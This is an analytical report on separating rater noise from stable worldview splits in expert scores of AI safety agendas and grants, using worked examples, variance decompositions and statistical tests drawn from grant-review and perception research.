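# Worldview disagreement and rater noise in expert assessments of AI safety agendas

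## What expert assessments of AI safety agendas are, and why agreement matters

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Philanthropists and governments fund much of this work, and the people who distribute the money mostly ask experts which work deserves it. An expert assessment here is a judgement of how much good a piece of AI safety work would do, usually expressed as a number.

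Funders of AI safety work rely on expert judgement because nobody can directly observe how much the work reduces risk. A charity that hands out bed nets can compare malaria cases in villages with and without nets. An AI safety organization is trying to lower the chance of a disaster that has not happened, and if the disaster never comes, no one can tell whether the organization helped prevent it. A funder can count the organization's papers and hires, but estimating how much they reduce risk requires a theory of how AI will develop and what would go wrong. Experts hold different theories and give different estimates, and the funder has to decide how to handle those differences.

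According to figures in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It has also reduced the approvals it requires, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for its AI teams, estimates that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, with most of it waiting on a tiny number of advisors. People who are hiring have a reason to stress a shortage. Still, with only one investigator and one approver, no one learns whether a third person would have scored the grant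 very differently.

### Who gives the ratings, and on what scales

An agenda is a line of research or policy work together with a theory of how it would reduce risk from AI. In interpretability, for example, researchers try to work out what goes on inside a neural network, hoping that developers could then catch a deceptive model before releasing it. A rating is the number an expert gives for the value of an agenda, an organization or a single grant. An expert can think well of interpretability and still rate an interpretability grant low because the applicant has never trained a model, so two experts who disagree about a grant may still agree about the agenda behind it.

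Grant evaluators produce many of these numbers. The Long-Term Future Fund made small early-stage grants until its managers decided in 2026 to close it. One manager took charge of each application and scored it from -5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 in August 2023. Some of the same managers plan to continue making grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which uses the same scale. Its *Our grantmaking process* gives a likely threshold between 2.5 and 3.

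The Long-Term Future Fund's scores were less exact than they look, because its managers mainly wanted to know whether a grant would meet the bar for funding and scored loosely when the answer was obvious. Two managers who gave a hopeless application -1 and -4 may have had no important disagreement about it.

Two British programmes assess proposals against separate criteria. One is the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that assessors will consider relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether anyone could act on the results, and whether the team and its budget are likely to deliver. A panel then judges the full proposals, and each funder in the coalition behind the project may score them by its own criteria. In the first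 round, AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The guidance defines relevance as fit with the project's objectives and says that proposals matching its published research priorities are particularly welcome, so a reviewer who thinks one of those priorities is a dead end has no obvious place to say so.

Reviewers of proposals for the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, score each criterion and then the proposal as a whole. The final score is the reviewer's overall judgment rather than a sum or average of the criterion scores. Two reviewers can therefore agree on every criterion and still give very different final scores, because they weight the criteria differently.

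Other evaluators estimate the value of additional funding or rank projects instead of giving scores. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn to make. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* covers a round with twelve evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders. For each application, they specified how much good an additional dollar would do as the grant grew, and a procedure called the S-process converted those curves into dollar amounts. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that opened its first round in 2026, asks evaluators which project should get money first, up to what point, and which should come next. Funders can then choose whose ranking to follow.

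Experts also assess agendas in surveys and interviews, outside grant review. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 experts a standard list of questions, including which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, how it would do so, and whether it could backfire. He asked them to answer from their own worldview and avoid deferring to others. Such answers are hard to average, but unlike a score alone, they include the experts' reasons.

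These differences in format make it hard to compare disagreement across sources. A three-point gap on a scale from -5 to +5 has no exact equivalent in a funding order or a curve. Even on the same scale, two evaluators who mildly suspect a grant of doing harm may score it differently. One may give it a positive score well below the funding bar, so that more enthusiastic colleagues can outvote him, while the other gives it a negative score.

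### One organization, scores of 9 and 2

Suppose two experts score the same organization from 0 to 10, and one gives it a 9 and the other a 2. The organization works on prosaic alignment, which means making AI systems safe by extending current machine-learning methods, without a new theory of intelligence. For example, it might train language models to help people check the work of stronger ones.

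The gap might be mostly error. Perhaps the first expert read the application after five bad ones and was relieved, while the second skipped the page with the team's best result. If both rated it again in a month, having forgotten their first answers, each might well give it a 6. Rater noise is this kind of variation, which reflects no stable belief and would change if the same rater judged again.

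Evaluators' working conditions make that easy to believe. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year, describes a round with over 200 applications and a nominal allowance of 30 hours. That comes to about nine minutes per application, before any meetings. He spent more time than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt he had too little. He also complains that recommenders had to combine many conflicting considerations when valuing a marginal dollar. A recommender who weighed those considerations a little differently on another day would enter a different number.

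But perhaps both experts meant what they said, and would give the same 9 and 2 next month or next year. The first thinks that the AI systems that matter will resemble today's, and that methods for supervising today's models will extend to them. The second thinks those methods will fail once a system is capable enough to fool the people and models checking it, so the organization's work won't help when it is needed. Neither has misread the application, and they may even agree that the team is excellent.

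A crux is a single belief that, if it changed, would change a rater's conclusion about an agenda. Here the crux is whether present methods will keep working on much more capable systems. People who disagree about this are often suspected of disagreeing about other things, such as how fast AI will progress or how much warning would come before a failure. A worldview is a set of linked beliefs about AI that changes which agendas look valuable, and a camp is a group of raters who share one. Whether experts' beliefs are actually linked in this way is an empirical question, and the word "camp" should not be taken to settle it.

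Interpretability provides a real example of a crux. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whom McLean interviewed, considered it essential because he saw no other way to rule out completely that a model is deceiving its makers. McLean also describes a more cautious view that the agenda is a speculative bet, because neural networks may contain no structure that people can understand. Someone who became convinced that they contain none would have to rate the agenda lower, however good its researchers were.

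Funders who set up these processes expect worldviews to matter. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund tried to judge each grant by "their subjective worldviews". After deciding to leave, they chose not to pass on the fund's name, mainly because, according to *Closing the LTFF*, its record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. The founder of Lightcone Commons wants participants with many worldviews and assumes many will strongly disagree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants who reapply in a later round that different people, possibly with different opinions, will probably read their application. None of these statements measures how much worldviews affect the ratings, which could also contain a good deal of noise.

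A wide gap in a real funding round isn't enough to establish its cause either. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran three parallel panels, called tracks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old and influential AI safety organization, received $1,561,000 on the recommendation of the Freedom Track, $46,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Fairness Track. A simulated evaluator, built from the average of all the recommenders' inputs, also gave it nothing. This gap resembles the one between the 9 and the 2. It is compatible with a deep split over the institute's work but doesn't establish one, because the tracks differed in other ways. They had different briefs, and the institute's president, Nate Soares, sat on the Main Track, where he presumably had to recuse himself. The figures are also allocations rather than ratings, and once one track has funded most of what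 an organization can use, the other tracks have less reason to give it another dollar.

### What the funder should do about the gap

If the gap between 9 and 2 is noise, the funder can cheaply reduce its effect by asking more raters and averaging their scores. Errors like those from one expert's relief and another's skipped page push scores in different directions, so they largely cancel with enough raters. The average of 9 and 2 is 5.5, which is a better guess than either score because it is close to the 6 that both experts would have given without these errors.

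If the gap comes from a crux, neither expert believes the score of 5.5. One thinks the organization is among the best available and the other thinks it is close to useless, yet 5.5 puts it level with an organization that both consider mediocre. A funder who is undecided about the crux might still accept 5.5 as a fair summary of the odds. But the funder can't tell from 5.5 alone that the value of the grant depends on one question, and that evidence on that question should move the score a long way up or down.

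Adding raters does not resolve a split between camps. It does reduce noise, because each new rater brings the average closer to what the group would say on reflection. But when experts are split, the average depends on whom the funder invites. Ten more experts from the first camp pull it toward 9, and ten more from the second pull it toward 2. Either way, the result looks more reliable because more experts contributed to it.

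When funders use a score threshold, disagreement between raters can determine which projects get funded. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund used an average score of 2.9 as its bar for funding. Under that rule, a project with two scores of 3 is funded, but one with a 5 and a 0 averages 2.5 and is not. That is the right outcome if the manager who gave the 5 misread the project in its favor. But if that manager understood the project and holds a well-founded view of AI that the other manager rejects, the fund has turned down what may have been its best application, and it will keep turning down similar ones as long as the same people do the scoring.

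The usual measure of agreement is single-rater reliability, the expected correlation between two randomly chosen raters' scores of the same items. At 1, you could predict either rater's scores exactly from the other's, and at 0, one rater's scores would not help you predict the other's. Low reliability is familiar from the review of science grants, where people often attribute it to chance. But it can result either from careless raters or from careful raters who belong to two camps, and the measure does not distinguish between these cases. Computing it also requires a set of organizations that several people have scored, so one 9 and one 2 are not enough.

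Stable disagreement can also come from differences in knowledge rather than worldview. The second expert may have worked with the organization's director and found him unreliable. Rereading the application would not change that opinion, which has nothing to do with the future of AI. In this case, the funder would probably do best to have the two experts talk, so that the first can learn what the second knows.

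In practice, the same gap between scores can have both causes. Suppose the two experts scored the organization many times, with no memory of their earlier answers, and the first averaged 8 while the second averaged 4. Then four of the original seven points were a lasting difference between them, and the other three were chance variation on that occasion. Averaging more ratings from each expert would remove the three points and leave the four. A funder therefore needs to estimate how much of the gap comes from each cause. Treating the whole gap as noise will average away a real dispute, but a funder will also back projects that somebody happened to overrate that day if they treat it all as principle.

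## Telling random error from systematic disagreement

Four points of the gap between the 9 and the 2 would remain even if the two experts rated the organization many times, but they don't necessarily reflect a disagreement about AI. The first expert may score everything high, belong to a camp that values this kind of work, or hold an opinion of this organization that nobody else shares. To tell these explanations apart, a funder needs scores from several raters on several items, and a model of what contributes to a score.

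### Five parts of a rating

A single rating can differ from the average of all scores in a round for five reasons. The shared value of an item is how far it stands above or below that average when every camp's opinion counts equally. Leniency is how much higher or lower one rater scores items in general than other raters do. A camp-by-item effect is the extra credit or penalty that members of one camp give a particular item. A stable personal effect is one rater's own lasting opinion of an item, which might come from a low opinion of a director he has worked with. Occasion noise is the remaining chance variation.

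On a scale where the average score is 5, the 9 and the 2 might break down like this:

| Part of the rating | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 5 | 5 |
| Shared value of the organization | +1 | +1 |
| Leniency | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Camp-by-item effect | +1 | −1 |
| Stable personal effect | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Occasion noise | +1 | −2 |
| Score | 9 | 2 |

Without the occasion noise, the columns add up to the lasting averages of 8 and 4. Only two of the four lasting points come from the camps.

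Nobody can work out such a table from two scores, but with more ratings, statisticians can estimate how much each part varies. They measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because the variances of independent parts add up to the variance of the scores. If camp-by-item effects account for half of the total variance, their variance share is 0.5. The share depends on both the panel and the items. Two opposed camps may show no camp effect when they rate thirty travel grants, yet split sharply over thirty research agendas.

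A rater's leniency is hard to interpret. An expert who thinks that almost no current work will help gives low scores throughout, and so does an expert who thinks well of the work but reserves high scores for exceptional work. Lavan and Sutherland (2024) faced the same ambiguity in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, where they asked people to rate strangers' voices for traits such as trustworthiness. A listener who scored every voice low might have distrusted them all or just avoided the top of the scale. Lavan and Sutherland therefore drew conclusions about personal taste only from listeners' reactions to particular voices. A funder who does the same with grant scores will discard any part of a worldview that lowers all scores equally.

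Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, similarly splits judges' errors into a bias common to all judges, a bias shared within a panel, an individual bias, and noise that is new at each judgement. No comparison among raters can reveal the common bias, so the methods below, which all rely on such comparisons, cannot correct for it. If every AI safety expert overrates organizations with famous founders, for example, the error becomes part of the shared value and looks like agreement about quality.

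### Stable differences count as noise in *Noise*

The best-known account of the subject draws the line in a different place. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein treat lasting differences between judges as noise too. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, restate the book's equations for cancer doctors:

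mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Bias here is the average error, the amount by which judges as a group miss in one direction. Level noise is a difference in leniency between judges, as when one oncologist consistently draws a larger outline around tumours than a colleague does. Pattern noise is the difference in how judges react to particular cases. It includes stable personal effects and occasion noise, which comes from tiredness or time pressure, and it would also include a camp-by-item effect. Two camps of AI safety experts who have held opposite views for ten years therefore count as a noisy system under the book's definitions.

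In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony stresses the word "unwanted" in the definition of noise. Disagreement can be unwanted even when each judge is consistent. If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one is wrong, and it doesn't help the patient that each would give the same diagnosis next week. The same holds for a grant applicant whose result depends on which evaluator reads the application.

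At least one of the experts who gave the 9 and the 2 is also wrong. But a patient's doctors can usually order another test, whereas nobody can yet settle how well present alignment methods will work on much more capable systems. While that question stays open, a funder can learn from a lasting difference between camps that the value of a grant depends on it, but can learn nothing from occasion noise. Kahneman himself separates a decision from the process that leads to it, and in Issues in Science and Technology's *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (2022) he says that diverse points of view are a very good thing during that process. This report therefore uses "rater noise" to mean only occasion noise, and names camps and personal opinions separately.

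The choice of words affects how one reads the published figures. Kahneman asked a large number of underwriters at an insurance company to price the same cases. Executives typically expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the actual figure was closer to 50%. That is a lot of noise in the book's sense. How much of it was rater noise is unknown, because comparing underwriters with each other can't separate careless errors from lasting differences in judgment, such as a long-held view that warehouses are a bad risk. To separate them, the company would have needed the same people to price the same cases twice.

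### The reliability of one rater and of an average

Single-rater reliability compares the variance of the shared value, S, with the variance of everything else, E:

R₁ = S / (S + E)

*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) uses this definition for grant review and notes that, under its model's assumptions, reliability equals the correlation between two reviewers' scores. If S is 1 and E is 4, the reliability is 0.2.

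Funders usually act on an average of several scores, which is more reliable than a single score. Averaging n raters leaves S as it was and divides E by n, provided that the raters' departures from the shared value are independent. The reliability of the average is then S / (S + E/n), which the Spearman-Brown formula expresses in terms of the single-rater figure:

Rₙ = n × R₁ / (1 + (n − 1) × R₁)

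With six raters and a single-rater reliability of 0.2, the reliability of their average rating is 1.2 / 2, or 0.6. With 76 raters it reaches 0.95, although any two of them still agree as little as before.

This growth with n has misled people. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) complain that psychologists report a high Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of all raters' average, as evidence that individuals agree. They cite work by Hönekopp on facial attractiveness in which alpha was 0.95 while private taste could contribute as much to the ratings as shared taste did. Anyone comparing funding rounds therefore needs to know whether a reported reliability is for one rater or the whole panel.

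Only some versions of the figure count differences in leniency. If one rater gives three grants 2, 4 and 6 and another gives them 4, 6 and 8, their scores correlate perfectly although no two are equal. Kramer and colleagues call this kind of agreement consistency, and they call agreement on the scores themselves absolute agreement. Erosheva and colleagues' simple model has no separate term for leniency, so differences between harsh and generous reviewers add to E. Counting leniency as error suits a fund with a fixed bar, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, where a generous manager gets more grants through. If a funder instead ranks applications that every rater has scored, leniency doesn't affect the ranking.

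Reliability also falls when the items are similar to each other. Suppose that across all applications, shared value has a variance of 4 and everything else has a variance of 4, so reliability is 0.5. If a shortlist keeps only the good applications, the variance of shared value might drop to 1 while the other variance stays at 4. Reliability would then drop to 0.2, even though the raters were just as careful. Erosheva and colleagues also warn that with two or three reviewers per proposal, standard methods can estimate S, the variance of shared value, as exactly zero when it is actually higher. A very low reliability figure from a small final round is therefore weak evidence of either noise or camps.

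The independence assumption causes the most trouble here because raters from one camp deviate from the shared value in the same direction. Arbuzov considers an extreme case in which twelve evaluators have biases that correlate at 0.9. Averaging their ratings reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it reduces noise to 0.29 of a single evaluator's.

### Two panels with the same agreement

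In two hypothetical panels of six, every expert rates the same long list of organizations. In the scattered panel, any two experts' ratings correlate at 0.2. The divided panel has two camps of three. Ratings correlate at 0.8 between experts in the same camp and at −0.2 between experts in different camps, so each camp tends slightly to dislike what the other likes.

Six people form fifteen pairs. In the divided panel, six of those pairs fall within a camp and nine run across, so the mean correlation is

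(6 × 0.8 − 9 × 0.2) / 15 = 0.2

which is exactly the figure for the scattered panel. Someone who reports only average agreement will describe the two panels in the same words.

The variance shares follow from the separate correlations. Two experts from the same camp have both the shared value and the camp effect in common, so those two shares add up to the same-camp correlation of 0.8. Two experts from opposite camps have the shared value in common but opposite camp effects, so the first share minus the second equals the cross-camp correlation of −0.2. The shared value therefore accounts for 0.3 of the variance and the camp effect for 0.5. The remaining 0.2 is noise, assuming for now that no panelist has stable personal opinions.

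| | Scattered panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise correlation | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Spearman-Brown reliability of the six-person average | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correlation of one expert with the mean of the other five | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Variance share of shared value | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Variance share of camp contrast | 0 | 0.5 |
| Variance share of everything else | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The third row gives another measure that Kramer and colleagues discuss, which doesn't distinguish the panels either. Kendall's W, a common measure of agreement between rankings, has the same limitation because it depends only on the average correlation among all pairs of raters. The divided panel has more shared value than its mean correlation of 0.2 suggests. In a small panel with two equal camps, most pairs contain raters from opposite camps, which lowers the mean.

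For the divided panel, the Spearman-Brown figure of 0.6 is wrong as a forecast. If the funder recruited another six people, again three from each camp, the camp effects would cancel in both panels' averages, which would correlate at 0.9. If the funder instead recruited six people from one camp, their apparent reliability would be 0.96. Six from the other camp would have the same apparent reliability, but the two panels' averages would correlate at −0.24. Each panel would be confident and internally consistent, but the two would tend to fund different organizations.

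### Asking the same person twice

Careful experts could still produce the scattered panel's low agreement, because the 0.8 of the variance they don't share could be stable personal opinion rather than occasion noise. A second round of ratings by the same people shows how much of it is each. If each expert's second scores correlate with their first at 0.2, all the unshared variance was noise. If they correlate at 0.9, only 0.1 of the total variance was noise and 0.7 was stable personal opinion.

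Lavan and Sutherland used this design. In their first experiment, each participant scored 84 voices or 84 faces on one trait from 1 to 9, in random order, and then scored all of them again. They split the variance in the voice scores into parts due to the voice, the listener, the combination of the two, and residual inconsistency. Without the second rating, they could not have separated the last two. Listeners mostly agreed in their impressions of gender, age and health. For trustworthiness, friendliness and competence, personal reactions mattered about as much as shared ones. A researcher who looked only at agreement between listeners could easily have mistaken those personal reactions for error.

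Re-rating also helps show how much agreement to expect between experts, since Kramer and colleagues treat a rater's agreement with himself as an upper bound on his agreement with others. If experts' repeated scores correlate at only 0.5, then the scores of two experts with identical lasting views would also correlate at about 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.2 between two experts' scores would then imply a correlation of 0.4 between their lasting views.

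This test can't show what a stable opinion is about. Kramer and colleagues report Hönekopp's beholder index, the proportion of lasting variance that comes from private taste. In the divided panel, such an index would count 0.5 of the lasting 0.8, or about 63%, as private taste. But the three people in each camp share that taste, and the index would be the same if all six had unrelated opinions. Stability isn't a sign of accuracy either. Kahneman told Issues in Science and Technology that underwriters never learn whether they set the right premium, yet grow confident once they begin agreeing with themselves. AI safety experts get about as little feedback on which agendas reduce risk.

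The method is awkward to apply to grants. Each voice in the experiment lasted under a second and was easy to forget among 83 others, but an expert who has studied an organization's plans will remember them, and probably his score too. If he repeats the score from memory, the test understates noise. If the funder waits a year, new models and results will have changed some experts' minds, and the test will count those reasonable changes as noise. An interval of several weeks is a compromise. Almost no expert will volunteer to re-rate all of a hundred applications, but a dozen would be enough for a first rough estimate.

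### Agreement within camps and across them

If the funder already knows who belongs to which camp, the simplest test is to compare the average correlation within camps with the average correlation across them. In the divided panel, the difference is 0.8 − (−0.2), or 1.0. In the scattered panel, it is zero however the raters are grouped.

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) developed a general form of this comparison for people who judge whether chatbot conversations are safe. One of their datasets has 350 conversations, each judged by 104 raters who differ in age, gender and race. For each demographic group, they divide the agreement among members by the agreement between members and outsiders. A ratio above 1 means that the group has a distinct perspective. A ratio below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with each other, which suggests a division that the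 grouping misses. The ratio doesn't work for groups as opposed as those in the divided panel, where it would be 0.8 / −0.2, or −4, and would rank a sharp split below no split. Subtracting the second agreement value from the first avoids this problem.

Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test to check whether chance could have produced a result. They shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters while keeping the scores fixed, recompute the measure, and repeat this many times. If few of the shuffled groupings give a value as extreme as the real one, the grouping probably matters. Ordinary significance tests would be misleading because they assume independent data, and scores from the same rater are related. A funder could run the same test with camp labels in place of demographic ones.

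With a small panel, however, there are few ways to shuffle the raters. Six raters can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, and the real split is one of them, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 however large the effect is. In the divided panel, the real split gives a difference of 1.0 and each of the nine other splits gives about −0.1. That pattern is very clear, but it would still miss the conventional threshold of 0.05.

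| Raters | Ways to split them into equal halves | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 462 | 0.002 |

The twelve evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round would be enough to tell random error from systematic disagreement if all of them had scored the same applications. In many rounds, each application gets two or three scores, and raters who overlap share only a few applications. Correlations between their scores are therefore very imprecise. The standard error of a correlation near zero is roughly 0.32 with ten shared applications and 0.07 with two hundred.

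Scoring more applications shows more precisely how these six people vote, and two hundred applications could establish beyond reasonable doubt that they vote as two blocs. But the permutation test tests whether the label, such as a belief about present alignment methods, is what the members of each bloc have in common. Six people differ in many ways, and a three-against-three split could equally be between the academics and the rest. Only more raters can help distinguish between these explanations.

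The labels also have to be assigned without using the scores. If an analyst looks through all 10 splits and calls the best one "the camps", that split will always rank first, even when the scores are random.

### Predicting ratings from beliefs collected earlier

A funder can label experts' worldviews independently of their ratings by asking them about likely cruxes before they see any applications. For example, it could ask how likely present alignment methods are to keep working as AI improves. If worldviews drive the ratings, the answers should predict which organizations each expert will favour.

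The order matters because people can adjust their beliefs to match their scores. An expert who has just given an interpretability group a 2 for other reasons may report more doubt about interpretability than he had before scoring. The scores can't have influenced answers about beliefs collected a month earlier, although the same long-standing attachments may still have shaped both.

To explain why experts put different organizations first, a belief has to predict how they score particular applications relative to others. If experts who are optimistic about current methods score every application a point higher, their optimism predicts only leniency. The funder needs to find an interaction, in which optimists rate prosaic alignment higher than pessimists do, but the gap disappears or reverses for an agenda such as work on an international treaty. It helps to write down the expected direction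 for each agenda in advance.

To test whether the crux question captures a real pattern in the ratings, an analyst can hide one expert's scores and check whether knowing his answer to the question makes them easier to predict. In the divided panel, the average of the two other experts who gave the same answer correlates with his scores at 0.84. The average of all five other experts correlates at only 0.33, because it includes the opposing camp's scores. In the scattered panel, the correlation is 0.26 whichever two colleagues are averaged, so using all five is better.

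In a long questionnaire, at least one question is likely to match the panel's split by chance. If ten yes-or-no questions each divide six experts three against three at random, the chance that at least one reproduces the panel's real split is about 65%. Statisticians can correct for the number of questions tried, and Prabhakaran and colleagues report their results both with and without such a correction. But with six raters, no correction can make a questionnaire of that length reliable, so the funder would do better to choose one or two cruxes beforehand.

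If a belief predicts an expert's rating, that doesn't show that the belief causes the rating. The expert may have learned both from the same supervisor, or may have come to believe in an agenda by working on it. If the belief doesn't predict the rating, worldviews may not matter, or the question may have been so vague that two people who both answered "likely" had different systems and different decades in mind.

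### Conditional ratings

Conditional ratings give better evidence of why experts disagree. The funder asks each expert to rate the organization twice, first assuming the crux is true and then assuming it is false, and to estimate the probability that it is true.

Suppose the experts who gave the 9 and the 2 would both give the organization a 10 if present methods will keep working and a 0 if they won't. The first thinks it 90% likely that they will, and the second 20%. Weighting by these probabilities gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.2 × 10 = 2. The experts agree about the organization, and the whole gap comes from one probability. Now suppose instead that the second expert would give it a 2 in both cases. Then his low rating doesn't depend on the crux, and the funder should ask what else explains it, perhaps doubts about the team.

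Most real answers would fall between these extremes, so it is useful to measure how much the gap shrinks once both experts accept the same assumption. If it shrinks from seven points to four, the crux explains part of the gap and something else explains the rest. This arithmetic requires scores that work like amounts of value, so that a 10 is worth twice a 5. Ordinary ratings probably don't work this way, and estimates in dollars or in risk reduced per dollar would suit the method better. If an expert's unconditional rating is far from the average implied by his conditional ratings and the probability he gives the assumption, the funder should ask him about it before using any of the numbers.

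Two studies outside AI safety used a related technique, asking people to judge as others would. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) defines a vicarious annotation as a rater's prediction of how someone from another group would label an item. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, one group of participants judged artworks and faces by their own taste and another judged them by other people's. A funder could likewise ask a reviewer who is pessimistic about current methods to predict how optimists would score each application. If the predictions are accurate, the reviewer understands the optimists' reasons but rejects them, so the split is unlikely to come from a lack of information.

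Predicting an opponent's rating is different from supposing that the opponent is right, though. A pessimist might predict a 9 because he thinks optimists are easily impressed, but give the organization a 4 himself when assuming that its methods will work. Conditional ratings avoid that problem but have others. Assuming one thing tends to change people's other assumptions, so an expert who imagines that present methods will succeed may also imagine slower progress or more careful companies. Some people find it hard to suppose seriously what they think is false. Experts who can see the purpose of the exercise may also exaggerate the change in their ratings to appear responsive to evidence. The funder can make the purpose less obvious by giving some experts only the "true" version and others only the "false" one, but this requires more experts.

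### Letting the scores suggest the camps

Sometimes the funder has ratings but no crux answers. Several statistical methods look for groups in the ratings alone.

Factor analysis, as used here, looks for a few patterns that explain why some raters' scores rise and fall together. Each pattern's eigenvalue measures how much of the raters' combined variance it explains. For the plain correlation table of the divided panel, the eigenvalues are 3.2, 2.0 and then four of 0.2. The largest corresponds to the contrast between the camps, and the second to the value that all six raters share. For the scattered panel, the eigenvalues are 2.0 and then five of 0.8. These show one weak common pattern and no sign of a second. So factor analysis can distinguish panels that have the same average agreement.

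Cultural consensus theory builds on this idea. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) devised it in *Culture as Consensus* for anthropologists who don't know the right answers to their questions or which informants are knowledgeable. The model estimates both at once. Informants who agree more with the others get higher competence scores, and their answers count for more in estimating the right answers.

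*What makes partnerships work?* (Mathews and Drake, 2026) lists the method's rules of thumb for whether there is a single consensus: the first eigenvalue should be more than three times the second, few or no people should have negative competence, and mean competence should be at least 0.5. In that study, 80 people ranked 18 reasons why partnerships between universities and nonprofits succeed. The paper also describes residual agreement, which is agreement within a subgroup that remains after the analyst has allowed for the common answer key. If an analyst could remove the shared value exactly, the experts' ratings in the divided panel would correlate at 0.71 within camps and −0.71 across them, while those in the scattered panel would not correlate.

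The rules need care on panels like these. The ratio of the first two eigenvalues is 1.6 in the divided panel and 2.5 in the scattered one, so both fail the three-to-one rule, although only the divided panel has camps. Many analysts first remove the variance unique to each rater. The scattered panel then passes the ratio test easily, but its mean competence is 0.45, just below the threshold. In the divided panel, three people would get negative competence scores on the main factor. *Physician professionalism*, a study of how doctors of different generations define the term, treats negative scores as a sign of more than one subgroup, which is the right reading here too. Taken literally, the scores would mean that half the experts are incompetent because they belong to the other camp, and the choice of which half would be arbitrary.

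Latent-class analysis assumes that people belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own typical answers. It estimates those answers and how likely each person is to belong to each group, so Gürkan and Suchow (2024) undersell it when they object, in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, that it finds subgroups without inferring the beliefs they share. However, it treats all members of a group as equally good examples of it, whereas a consensus model allows some to know or express the group's view better than others.

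Gürkan and Suchow's model allows several consensuses and does not require the analyst to set their number in advance. They applied it to a 2021 survey in which 2,105 American adults answered 62 questions about AI, and found four groups, of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. One group was consistently more positive than the rest and another was consistently more negative. In grant ratings, such a difference would look like leniency, so a funder would have to check whether the groups also ranked the applications differently before calling them camps.

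Sample size is the main obstacle to using these models on expert panels. *Physician professionalism* needed at least 28 participants per cohort to reach its target accuracy at a moderate level of agreement. Groups that agree more closely can be smaller, but an AI safety funding round rarely has even 28 evaluators in total, so the methods suit surveys better. The results also tend to reflect the model's assumptions. A latent-class model with two classes will divide people into two classes even if their beliefs range smoothly from optimism to pessimism, and factor analysis will describe two sharply separate camps as positions along a line. The resulting labels are guesses that should be checked against crux answers or a fresh set of ratings.

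### Other causes of an apparent split

Differences in worldview can produce stable ratings, with high agreement within camps and low agreement across them, but so can at least four other causes. A funder who finds this pattern could therefore be wrong to attribute it to worldviews.

Raters may read the scale differently. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that "outstanding performer" doesn't mean the same thing to everyone, and that people agree more when they compare two employees than when they grade one. Subtracting each rater's average removes differences in leniency, but only if everyone scored similar applications. If one rater received better applications than the others, subtraction would erase a real difference in quality. Subtraction also can't fix a disagreement about what the numbers mean. Suppose half the raters use negative scores for grants they think harmful, and the other half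 use them for any grant they would reject. The two halves will differ most on weak but harmless applications, and the pattern will look like a camp-by-item effect. Rankings remove much of this problem, and so do written examples of what a 3 or a −2 means.

Expertise can divide a panel as well. Three machine-learning researchers may notice that a proposed experiment can't work, while three policy specialists assume it will. Their scores will then split into two groups. If the researchers are also the ones who are pessimistic about current methods, answers to the crux question will predict the split very well, even though expertise caused it. Comparing people with similar training who answer the crux question differently avoids this problem, but a small field may have only two or three such people. Another option is to give everyone the same technical review and see whether the policy specialists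 change their scores. The split should narrow if it came from a difference in knowledge, but mostly remain if it came from worldview.

Deference creates agreement that isn't independent. Sibony gives the example of three people forecasting inflation. Their answers will differ widely if they write them down separately, but will converge if their boss speaks first. Similarly, evaluators who talk mainly to their friends before scoring will raise the correlation within each circle of friends, and the circles will look like camps. Funders can prevent this by collecting scores before any discussion, though that won't undo the effects of years of shared reading. If three experts rate an agenda low because they all trust the same senior researcher, their agreement of 0.8 is stable and predictable and may well reflect a worldview, but it is little more evidence than that one researcher's opinion.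 Asking each expert for their reasons, and for what they would think if they had never heard the researcher's view, can give some indication of how much of the agreement comes from deference.

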